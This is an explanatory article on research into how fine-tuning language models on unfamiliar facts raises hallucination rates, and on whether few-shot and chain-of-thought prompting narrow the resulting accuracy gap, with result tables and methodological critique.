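# Can chain-of-thought prompting offset factual errors introduced by fine-tuning?

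## Background: how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts causes errors

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first pre-train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. This also stores many facts in the weights. The facts a model can produce from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine, are called its parametric knowledge.

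After pre-training comes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on example questions with target answers, usually to make it respond in a useful form. Those answers often contain facts, some of which may be new to the model. Several research groups have found that training on such facts can make a model worse at other factual questions, including some it used to get right. Research on prompting has found that models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. If step-by-step prompting also helped the model recall the lost facts, developers could correct some of these errors without retraining it.

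### Asking a model for a fact

The usual test is closed-book question answering, in which the model receives a question without any accompanying text that might contain the answer. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the name in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. For example, the model might be asked, "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is a district of Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda.

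Exact-match scoring accepts a model's answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, typically after lowercasing both and removing articles and punctuation. If the reference answer is "Punta Gorda", it rejects "Belmopan", the national capital, but also "Punta Gorda Town", which is correct. The method is easy to apply but somewhat harsh. Roberts and colleagues manually checked 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong and found that only 62% were real errors. The rest were correct answers in different words, correct answers missing from the reference list, or replies to questions that nobody could answer without knowing their date or source.

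Direct prompting asks the question alone and takes the model's immediate answer. Few-shot prompting first gives a few solved examples, such as the capital of Bavaria with the answer "Munich" and the capital of Tuscany with the answer "Florence", and then asks for the capital of Toledo District in Belize. The examples show what kind of answer is expected but contain no information about Belize.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a version in which each solved example includes its working as well as its answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also be enough. For Toledo District, the model might write that the district is in the far south of Belize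 and that its main town is the port of Punta Gorda, and then give the name as its answer.

Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. An arithmetic word problem usually contains the numbers needed to solve it. But a model can't deduce the name of a district capital from the question, so reasoning steps help little unless they retrieve a stored fact or narrow the possible answers for a guess.

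### Deciding what a model already knows

Nobody can simply read a list of facts off the weights, so calling a fact "new to the model" requires a test. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised one that several later studies borrowed. For every question they assembled ten different prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind of question. Under each prompt they collected one greedy answer, for which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and sixteen sampled answers, for which it chooses among likely tokens with some randomness. That makes 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. The correct ones among them determine the grade:

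| Grade | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
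| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Toledo question shows why one attempt would not be enough. With the same weights, the model's greedy answer was Punta Gorda under some prompts and Belmopan under others.

The Unknown grade seems fairly reliable. After fine-tuning, no model in the comparison of grades answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also checked 100 answers that exact match had rejected and found that 90 were truly wrong, a better rate than in the earlier hand check. Still, the grade is based on 170 failed attempts, and a model could in principle fail all of them even if the fact is still in its weights.

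Other researchers define known facts differently. *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) counts a fact as known if the model gets it right under at least one few-shot prompt. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) mostly uses the prominence of the question's subject on Wikipedia as a proxy. A fact is therefore known if the model could produce it before fine-tuning under a stated test and unfamiliar if it could not, so its classification can depend on the test.

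### What happens when a model learns unfamiliar facts

After the grading, Gekhman and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on examples from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions about birthplaces, capitals, record labels and so on, built from Wikidata entries. Every training set contained 6,142 examples, and only the share of Unknown ones varied. No subject or answer from the test questions appeared in the training data, so the test measured how fine-tuning affected the model's answers about facts outside the training set.

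They trained each copy for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and examined it at two points. The early stop, after 5 to 10 epochs, is the checkpoint with the best result on a separate validation set. Convergence is the end of training, when the model reproduces every training answer.

The model fitted known examples quickly and unfamiliar ones much more slowly. With an even mix of the two, validation accuracy peaked when the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a few of the unfamiliar ones, and then sank as it fitted the rest. Pooling all the training runs, the researchers found that a straight line described test accuracy (in percent) well:

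$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unfamiliar}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the training set, and the other two counts cover only the examples that the model has fitted so far. The linear formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Fitting an unfamiliar example lowers accuracy by about as much as fitting a known one raises it. For a model that has fitted only unfamiliar examples, the formula gives an accuracy of 28.6%, compared with a measured 25.8%, so it is a decent but inexact approximation.

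Gekhman and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell only because a fixed-size training set with more unfamiliar examples has fewer known ones. They removed the unfamiliar examples and retrained on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. At convergence, the models trained on the smaller sets were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the share of examples removed. So the unfamiliar examples themselves reduced accuracy, mostly after the model had fitted them.

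Training sets made up of a single grade give the clearest view of the damage. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly:

| Grade of all training examples | All questions, early stop | All questions, convergence | HighlyKnown questions, early stop | HighlyKnown questions, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
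| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The bottom right figure is striking because the model had produced these facts under all ten prompts before fine-tuning, yet got more than two in five of them wrong afterwards. A hallucination is a fluent but false answer, and in these studies the word usually means a wrong answer to a question that the model used to answer correctly. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the kinds that were present. Training on where places are located could thus make answers about who founded a company less accurate.

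Early stopping works because the model learns the task from Known examples within a few epochs, before it has fitted most of the Unknown ones. The protection is incomplete, since even with early stopping, the model trained only on Unknown examples scored 6 points below the one trained on MaybeKnown examples. Most of the gap came from MaybeKnown questions, of which it answered 52.9% correctly, compared with 69.9% for the other model. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that early stopping may work less well when developers fine-tune on many tasks at once, since each task can have a different best stopping point.

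These results all came from one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and found the same pattern. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts outside the training set rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unfamiliar facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left the unfamiliar facts out.

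When a model stops answering a question correctly after fine-tuning, either its weights no longer encode the fact (a storage loss) or they still encode it but the usual question no longer brings it out (an access failure). Gekhman and colleagues counted both as hallucinations and did not determine which had occurred. A better prompt might get around an access failure, but it can't recover a fact after a storage loss.

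### Early explanations

Gekhman and colleagues favoured a behavioural explanation, in which the model learns from unfamiliar examples to give answers that aren't based on what it knows. Two other papers from 2024 proposed more specific mechanisms.

Ghosal and colleagues studied attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token in the text influences the next prediction. When asked for a minor figure's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that name, or it can guess a common occupation such as "actor". In a simplified one-layer model, they proved that each training example shifts attention towards the tokens that point more strongly to the correct answer. These are the name if the fact is well stored and the generic wording of the question if it is poorly stored. In the second case, the shift affects every question with the same wording. This causes an access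 failure, as described above, because facts about other people stay in the weights but the model attends less to the names needed to recall them.

Their cleanest experiment used questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One training set asked about famous subjects and the other about obscure ones. On test questions with different answers, the model trained on famous subjects scored 44.5% and the one trained on obscure subjects 37.4%. Both beat the 20.1% score without fine-tuning, so training on obscure subjects still helped, but less. A Llama model trained on the obscure set also attended less to the subject's name, as the theory predicts. In a companion simulation, every fact in the fine-tuning data had already occurred in pre-training, which suggests that weakly stored facts can do harm even when they aren't new.

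The second proposal is about the form wrong answers take. According to Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, a model that has no useful associations for a training question can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. It then gives this "blind guess" whenever a question is unfamiliar. In a multiple-choice test, they made B and C the only correct letters among the unfamiliar training examples. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C. In a trivia test, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions instead, the reply no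 longer depended on familiarity.

This explains errors on unfamiliar questions better than it explains the loss of known facts. But Gekhman and colleagues found that relabelling the unfamiliar examples also reduces that loss. With an even mix of known and unfamiliar examples, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at convergence. When they changed the unfamiliar answers to "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%, although it answered slightly fewer questions.

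Later work has tested these accounts. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that attention to the key name falls as the share of unfamiliar facts rises, and that keeping the attention layers close to their original behaviour during training prevents many of the errors. On some test questions, though, errors decreased even as attention to the name fell further, so reduced attention can't be the whole explanation. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that learning about new people quickly corrupted the facts small models had already stored. Kaplan and colleagues trace most of the damage to interference between new facts and similar old ones.

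### The factuality gap

Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of a model only on known facts (the known-tuned model) and another only on unfamiliar facts (the unknown-tuned model), then give both the same test. Gong and colleagues use the term "factuality gap" for the known-tuned model's accuracy minus the unknown-tuned model's.

Suppose that on a 100-question test with direct prompting, the known-tuned model gets 40 right and the unknown-tuned model gets 28, a gap of 12 points. With a different prompt, the scores become 43 and 41, which is roughly what Gong and colleagues measured for one Llama model. The gap shrinks to 2 points, but the unknown-tuned model still gets 59 questions wrong. The gap would also shrink to 2 points if the known-tuned model dropped to 30 and the unknown-tuned model stayed at 28, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the unknown-tuned model improved.

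Closing the gap between the two models can still leave many errors, because the gap excludes questions that both get wrong. About a third of the test questions in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues were graded Unknown, and fine-tuning on known facts did almost nothing for those. Even a prompt that undid all the harm from unfamiliar training data would leave them unanswered. It might help a model recall the name Punta Gorda if the model could once produce it, but that would not supply a name the model never stored.

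Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Can a prompt, which changes only the model's input, undo an effect of that training?

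## The controlled comparison on short factual questions

In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong and colleagues gave known-tuned and unknown-tuned models the same short factual questions under three kinds of prompt. With direct prompting, the known-tuned models scored 5.5 to 16.5 percentage points higher. When the prompt included four solved examples with reasoning steps, the gap was at most 5 points, and the unknown-tuned model was slightly ahead in two of the sixteen comparisons.

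### Models, facts and prompts

The experiment used four models of similar size: two base models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and an instruct version of each. The base models had only been pre-trained, while the developers had already fine-tuned the instruct versions to follow requests.

Gong and colleagues took the questions from two datasets, EntityQuestions and PopQA. They used 12 kinds of question from EntityQuestions, following the setup of Gekhman and colleagues. PopQA has about 14,000 questions built from templates such as "Who was the director of ...?" Roughly 60% of them ask for a director, screenwriter, producer, author or genre, according to counts in *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors and pre-training.

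The researchers sorted the training questions separately for each model, since different models know different facts. On EntityQuestions they collected 170 answers per question, as Gekhman and colleagues had done, but counted a fact as known if even one answer was correct. This test is much looser than the HighlyKnown grade, so a "known" training set here mixes facts the model always gets right with facts it rarely gets right.

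For PopQA, which is smaller, they used only three prompts, or 51 answers per question. This matters for facts that a model rarely recalls. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 1% of attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails every time is then

$$0.99^{170} \approx 0.18 \ \text{(EntityQuestions)}, \qquad 0.99^{51} \approx 0.60 \ \text{(PopQA)}.$$

So the unfamiliar set for PopQA probably contains more half-known facts, which may partly explain why the direct gaps are smaller there.

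Later work suggests that models store some of the facts they fail to produce in such tests. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 answers to each test question, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for correct answers about other facts. Afterwards, the models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the test questions they had failed in all 128 attempts.

After the sorting, Gong and colleagues balanced the two training sets so that each kind of question appeared equally often in both. For Llama base, this left 28,337 examples per set on EntityQuestions and 3,659 on PopQA, and the numbers for the other models were similar. They trained both models in each pair for 20 epochs with identical settings, so any difference between the two, apart from chance, should come from the facts in their training data.

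The test sets contained 2,000 questions from EntityQuestions, of the same 12 kinds, and 2,858 from PopQA. The researchers drew these at random without sorting them by what the models knew, so the tests include facts that the original model could not have produced. They used greedy decoding and scored answers by exact match. As in the earlier work, they report results for an early stop and for convergence. The early stop here is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the evaluation questions.

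For few-shot prompting, Gong and colleagues placed four solved examples before each question, all of them known facts. For chain-of-thought prompting, they added a short "analysis" between the question and answer of each example. A GPT-4-class model from OpenAI wrote these analyses, with instructions to briefly describe the entity in the question in a way that leads to the answer. For a question about the capital of Tuscany, the analysis might be that Tuscany is a region of central Italy whose largest city lies on the Arno, followed by the answer "Florence". The fine-tuned model is supposed to follow the pattern and write its own analysis of the new entity before answering, either from information in its weights or by guessing.

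### How far the gap narrows

The table gives the factuality gap in percentage points, calculated from the accuracy scores in the paper. A negative number means the unknown-tuned model scored higher.

| Model and checkpoint | EntityQuestions, direct | EntityQuestions, few-shot | EntityQuestions, chain-of-thought | PopQA, direct | PopQA, few-shot | PopQA, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
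| Llama base, early stop | 12.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 5.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama base, convergence | 13.7 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama Instruct, early stop | 10.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama Instruct, convergence | 12.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Mistral base, early stop | 14.9 | −0.3 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral base, convergence | 16.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
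| Mistral Instruct, early stop | 9.4 | 1.0 | −2.1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Instruct, convergence | 13.6 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Every direct gap is larger at convergence than at the early stop, which fits the earlier finding that most of the damage comes late in training. Chain-of-thought prompting reduces all sixteen gaps, most of them by a large amount. Multiple-choice questions and written biographies gave less regular results.

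The scores behind the table show that with reasoning steps, both versions of Llama base improved at the early stop on EntityQuestions. The unknown-tuned model rose from 28.3% to 41.6% and the known-tuned model from 40.3% to 43.5%. For Mistral Instruct at the same point, the unknown-tuned model rose from 26.0% to 35.3%, but the known-tuned model fell from 35.4% to 33.2%. The known-tuned model's decline accounts for about a fifth of the change in the gap between the two Mistral models.

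The scores also remain low. Llama base has the highest score in the table's sixteen comparisons, at 43.5%. Even with the most helpful prompt, no unknown-tuned model scores above 41.6%, so the best one still gets more than half the questions wrong. Many of those questions probably concern facts that the original model never stored in a usable form.

### Examples and reasoning steps

At the early stop, plain examples close most of the gap on EntityQuestions, cutting the average across the four models from 11.7 points to 1.4. Adding the reasoning steps cuts it to 0.7. At convergence, the examples cut the average from 14.1 to 7.2, and the steps cut it further to 3.5. The steps reduce the gap by more points in models that have trained for longer and fitted the unfamiliar facts.

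Two models account for nearly all of the average extra reduction at convergence. For Mistral Instruct, plain examples reduced the gap only from 13.6 to 12.7, and adding the steps reduced it to 2.6. For Llama base, adding the steps reduced the gap from 7.8 to 3.3. For each of the other two models, adding the steps changed the gap by only 0.1 point.

The steps still helped those two models. For Mistral base at convergence, they raised the unknown-tuned model from 25.1% to 33.0% and the known-tuned model from 30.2% to 38.0%. Because both gained almost 8 points, the gap between them stayed at about 5 points and doesn't reflect the improvement, which was one of the larger ones in the experiment.

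Mistral base at the early stop is the oddest case. Four plain examples seem to have eliminated a gap of 14.9 points, but partly by lowering the known-tuned model from 36.1% to 31.4%, while the unknown-tuned model rose from 21.2% to 31.7%. Adding the steps raised the known-tuned model to 38.3% and the unknown-tuned model to 35.4%. This reopened a gap of 2.9 points, but the prompt with steps is clearly better for both models than the plain examples.

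On PopQA, the plain examples and the steps contribute more evenly. Plain examples reduce the average gap from 6.1 to 1.6 points at the early stop and from 9.9 to 2.9 at convergence, and the steps remove most of the rest. For Llama base at the early stop, the unknown-tuned model ends up ahead, 39.8% to 38.8%.

Reasoning, in the usual sense, may not explain the effect of the steps, because a question about somebody's birthplace usually leaves little to infer. The added analyses also make the prompt longer, supply facts about the example entities, and lead the model to write about the new entity before it answers. The benefit may come from writing down related facts, since *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that such facts improve a model's answers even with its reasoning switched off. A control prompt with equally long but uninformative analyses would help separate these possibilities.

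### Known and unfamiliar facts as examples

Few-shot examples could work simply by showing the model what an answer looks like. If so, it shouldn't matter whether the model already knows the facts in them. Gong and colleagues tested this by replacing the four known examples with four unfamiliar ones, which were equally true and had the same form. These are the accuracy scores, in percent, of the unknown-tuned models on EntityQuestions:

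| Unknown-tuned model | Direct prompting | Four unfamiliar examples | Four known examples | Four known examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, early stop | 28.3 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 41.6 |
| Llama base, convergence | 24.8 | 29.6 | 32.1 | 39.0 |
| Llama Instruct, early stop | 28.7 | 33.3 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama Instruct, convergence | 25.0 | 26.2 | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Mistral base, early stop | 21.2 | 26.6 | 31.7 | 35.4 |
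| Mistral base, convergence | 18.0 | 18.5 | 25.1 | 33.0 |
| Mistral Instruct, early stop | 26.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 35.3 |
| Mistral Instruct, convergence | 20.9 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 30.1 |

Known examples help more than unfamiliar ones in every row. At the early stop, unfamiliar examples add almost 6 points on average, compared with about 9 for known examples. At convergence, they add only about 1 point, compared with 6 for known examples, and they make Mistral Instruct slightly worse. The form of the examples therefore can't explain the whole benefit, at least on this dataset.

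One possible explanation is that an example works partly by prompting the model to repeat what it would do with that example. The model can connect the name to the answer from memory if it knows the fact, but not if the fact is unfamiliar. An example with an unfamiliar fact also resembles the training data that caused the errors. This is a guess, and Gong and colleagues offer a different explanation based on links in a knowledge graph.

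On PopQA, the choice between known and unfamiliar examples affected the Llama models' scores but made almost no difference for the Mistral models. The unknown-tuned Llama base model at the early stop scored 37.1% with known examples and 32.6% with unfamiliar ones. The two scores were 29.0% and 28.9% for Mistral base, and almost as close for Mistral Instruct. The looser sorting on PopQA may have blurred the difference between the two sets of examples, although that wouldn't explain why the Llama models' scores still differed.

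The source of the examples mattered less for the known-tuned models. On EntityQuestions at the early stop, Llama base scored 41.8% with known examples and 41.5% with unfamiliar ones. Mistral base did better with unfamiliar examples, at 33.8% compared with 31.4%. Choosing known examples therefore looks like an easy precaution that mainly benefits models with the more harmful training data.

### Prompt selection and chance

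Gong and colleagues wrote three sets of prompts and tested both models in each pair on all of them. They reported results for the set on which the unknown-tuned model scored highest. This tends to narrow the measured gap, because the reported set is always the best of the three for the unknown-tuned model but may not be for the other model.

The likely size of the bias depends on how much scores vary between prompts. The best of three independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the unknown-tuned model's score varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other model's score doesn't move in the same direction, picking the best set shrinks the gap by roughly 0.85 points. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the bias would be about 2.5 points, enough to account for several of the smallest gaps.

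In a few cases, the known-tuned model did better with direct prompting than with the prompt chosen for the other model. As a rough check on whether this matters, suppose each model used whichever of the three methods (direct, few-shot or chain-of-thought) gave it the highest score. The average gap on EntityQuestions would then be 1.3 points at the early stop and 4.0 at convergence. These gaps are slightly larger than the 0.7 and 3.5 points when all models use chain-of-thought prompting, but far smaller than the 11.7 and 14.1 points with direct prompting. The main result therefore doesn't depend on giving the known-tuned model a bad prompt, though this check can't remove the bias from choosing among the three prompt sets, since the paper reports only the winning set.

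Chance could also explain the small gaps. A score of 40% on 2,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of less than 3 points could easily be noise. The gap's actual standard error is probably somewhat lower because both models answer the same questions, but it doesn't include variation between training runs. The 2.1-point lead of the unknown-tuned Mistral Instruct model is therefore weak evidence that it had become the better model. Chance or the choice among three prompts is much less likely to explain a drop from 12 points to 2.

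An independent replication would tell us more than these calculations. The closest work so far covers the fine-tuning half of the experiment. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a general fine-tuning dataset into individual claims and removed those the original model could not recall consistently. They then asked a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write about 500 real-world entities. Evidence supported 76.6% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.2% after fine-tuning on the cleaned data. Part of the improvement came from caution, since the second model refused 55 requests rather than 2 and made fewer supported claims in total. In a separate experiment, they varied only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data and again found that unfamiliar claims had a harmful effect.

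That strengthens the evidence for a factuality gap and extends it to long answers. It leaves open whether examples and reasoning steps narrow the gap in other models or when other researchers run the tests.

### Recovered facts or a general gain

If the narrowing is real, the unknown-tuned model may have recovered facts that it lost in fine-tuning, or the prompt may help almost any model answer more questions. Giving the same prompts to the original model, before any of this fine-tuning, would test which explanation is right, but the few-shot and chain-of-thought results cover only the two fine-tuned models.

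The original model's score with the reasoning prompt is missing, and it could change the interpretation considerably. With that prompt, the unknown-tuned Llama base model reached 41.6% on EntityQuestions. If the original model also scored about 42%, the prompt restored roughly as much accuracy as fine-tuning had taken away. If the original scored 50%, both fine-tuned models lost a good deal of accuracy, which the small gap between them would not reveal.

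There is evidence that models without this damage can gain from reasoning too. Yang and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on three instruct models, including Llama-3.1-8B, before any further training. It raised accuracy on factual questions, though not consistently across models and datasets. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the instruction to "think step-by-step" improved the answers of four models that already reason by default. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the gains were 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions.

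Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, estimated how many errors can be corrected this way. They gave 16 instruct models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. When the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The token gives away part of the answer, so a correction doesn't by itself prove that the model had stored the fact, but the models also corrected most of the same errors without the token when they sampled answers with reasoning. Nobody had fine-tuned these models specifically on unfamiliar facts, so when a reasoning prompt corrects errors after such fine-tuning, a good share of those errors may have existed before it.

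Averaged over both checkpoints on EntityQuestions, chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of the unknown-tuned models by 12.5 points and those of the known-tuned models by 1.7. This difference is the best argument against a purely general gain, which would have raised both by the same amount, and it implies that something about the unknown-tuned models left them with more to gain.

The gap between the known-tuned and unknown-tuned models on direct questions may not be due only to lost knowledge. Fine-tuning on known facts may teach a model to recall what it knows when asked directly, which would leave less for a prompt to add. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on PopQA raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on new PopQA questions from 23.5% to 29.5%, although fine-tuning the same model on two other datasets slightly lowered its accuracy on those datasets. If so, part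 of the direct gap is a benefit that the unknown-tuned model missed, and a prompt that closed this part would be making up for missing training rather than repairing damage.

Fine-tuning must also do some real damage, because Gekhman and colleagues saw a model lose facts that it had reliably produced before. A comparison that starts from the fine-tuned models cannot separate the two effects.

Another paper's score for the original model can't serve as the baseline either, because the papers graded answers differently. With direct prompting, Gong and colleagues' unknown-tuned Llama Instruct model scored 30.1% on PopQA at the early stop, where only exact matches counted. Yang and colleagues measured 23.5% for the original model, so training on unfamiliar facts would seem to have helped, but they had another language model judge whether the answer was right. *DECK* (2026), a paper on classifying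 hallucinations, gives 38.3% for the closely related Llama-3-8B, which would suggest a substantial loss, but its scoring accepts any reply that contains a listed form of the correct name.

Even the right overall score would leave some doubt, because accuracy doesn't show which questions a model gets right. For example, suppose the original model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes it lose 15 of these and gain 3 others, for a score of 28, and a step-by-step prompt then raises it to 41. The score would be 41 whether the 13 additional answers were all among the 15 lost facts or were mostly facts that the original model had never produced when asked directly.

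A clean test would therefore check whether the new prompt restores correct answers to individual questions that the model got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards. It would also need to run the same prompts on the original model and sample answers enough times to rule out lucky guesses. Kaplan and colleagues already use a suitable set of questions, the HighlyKnown facts outside the training set. Adding few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts to that setup would measure recovery much more directly than the factuality gap does.

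### What few-shot evaluation can hide

Based on the same results, Gong and colleagues warn that a common method of comparing data-selection algorithms can mislead. Developers often have far more fine-tuning data than they want to use, and researchers have proposed many algorithms for choosing the best part of it. Researchers often compare these algorithms by fine-tuning a separate model on each selection and testing all the models with few-shot prompts. If the prompts compensate for poor training data, a good selection and a bad one can produce similar results.

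For Mistral base on PopQA, the models trained on known and unfamiliar facts differ at convergence by 11.1 points with direct prompting and by 0.1 with chain-of-thought prompting. A researcher who ran only the chain-of-thought test would conclude that the choice of facts made no difference, but users who asked the two models plain questions would notice one. Gong and colleagues recommend a broader evaluation. In practice, this would mean reporting direct scores alongside few-shot ones and giving most weight to the kind of prompt the finished product will use.

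They also tested whether prompts can make up for a small training set. They fine-tuned Llama base and Mistral base on all 11,409 PopQA training questions, and other copies on a random 5% of them (561 questions). Each model trained for 10 epochs, with early stopping. When tested with the same kind of prompts as before, the copies trained on 5% of the questions did about as well as those trained on all of them.

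Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that a good prompt can compensate for limited training data. That fits their other results, but the finding can be read differently. PopQA has only about 15 kinds of question, so 561 examples average almost 40 of each kind. That may well be enough for a model to learn what a good answer looks like, in which case the other 95% of the data would have added little and the prompt had little to compensate for.

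The full dataset may also be a weak baseline. In *KaFT*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on an entire question-answering dataset usually gives suboptimal results, because some of the training answers conflict with what the model already knows. A random 5% contains about the same proportion of unfamiliar facts as the full dataset, but far fewer of them. If fitting those facts does harm, the larger dataset gives the model more practice but also does more damage, and the two effects could partly cancel out even without a helpful prompt.

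## Where the gap stays or grows: multiple choice, biographies and reworded questions

Examples and reasoning steps narrowed the factuality gap on short questions about people, places and works, but not on every task. When Gong and colleagues ran the same comparison on multiple-choice questions and biographies, the multiple-choice gap grew fivefold for one model.

### Multiple choice

MMLU is a collection of four-option questions from 57 subjects, among them law, medicine and mathematics. Depending on the model, each training set held between 2,724 and 4,128 questions. The test set had 1,531, and the prompts contained three solved examples instead of four. These are the gaps in percentage points:

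| Model and checkpoint | Direct | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, early stop | 2.6 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama base, convergence | 3.2 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama Instruct, early stop | 2.3 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama Instruct, convergence | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Mistral base, early stop | 7.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Mistral base, convergence | 8.3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mistral Instruct, early stop | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
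| Mistral Instruct, convergence | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

Llama base is the clear exception. Averaged over the other three models, chain-of-thought prompting reduced the gap from 3.9 to 2.4 points at the early stop and from 5.3 to 2.3 at convergence. A gap measured on 1,531 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so many of the smaller changes could be noise, though a 10-point jump is too large to be explained that way.

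The gap widened even though the prompt helped both models. With plain examples, the unknown-tuned Llama base model rose from 34.9% to 54.8% at the early stop, a larger gain than any in the short-question experiment. The known-tuned model rose even more, from 37.5% to 67.6%. The choice among three prompt sets can't explain the wider gap, because that choice favoured the unknown-tuned model.

Gong and colleagues suggest that MMLU behaves differently because its questions are complex and varied, and that reasoning steps may make the prompts too long. Varied questions should have caused trouble for all four models, yet the gap for Mistral base narrowed. Prompt length can't explain the widening either, because the gap for Llama base had already reached 12.8 points with plain examples.

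Length might explain why adding the steps then lowered both Llama base scores at the early stop, to 56.6% and 45.8%. The content of the steps may also have contributed. As in the short-question prompts, the steps only described an entity in each example question, which suits a question about somebody's birthplace. But one MMLU question asks for the order of the cyclic subgroup of Z_24 generated by 18. The answer is 4, which is 24 divided by the greatest common divisor of 18 and 24, and describing the group doesn't perform that calculation.

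### Why the direct scores look too low

The direct scores on MMLU are strangely low. After fine-tuning on thousands of MMLU questions, every model scored between 26% and 37%, while random guessing among four options gives 25%. Models fine-tuned on EntityQuestions, which has no multiple-choice questions, scored between 61% and 70% on a different sample of MMLU questions. Fine-tuning on MMLU surely didn't erase half of what a model knew about MMLU's subjects.

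A likelier explanation is the way the researchers collected answers. The MMLU prompt asked for the letter and then the text of the option, in the form "Choice:content", but the test settings cut every answer off after ten tokens, and many MMLU options are longer than that. If exact match required the full text, a model could choose the right option and still score zero. The few-shot runs must have avoided most of this loss, perhaps because the examples changed the form of the answers or because those runs had a higher limit.

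Two other results fit this account. With plain examples, the known-tuned Llama base model scored 67.6%, close to the 67.1% of its counterpart fine-tuned on EntityQuestions, so the examples seem to have restored it to a normal level. Replacing known examples with unfamiliar ones changed the two Llama base scores by a point or less, whereas on EntityQuestions known examples had a clear advantage.

If this is right, the direct gap of 2.6 points understates how much the two Llama base models differ in what they can answer, and the few-shot gap of 12.8 points is closer to the real difference. But lost answers probably explain only part of why the direct gap is smaller. The known-tuned model's direct score is 55% of its few-shot score. If the other model had also kept 55%, the gap would have shrunk from 12.8 points to about 7, not 2.6.

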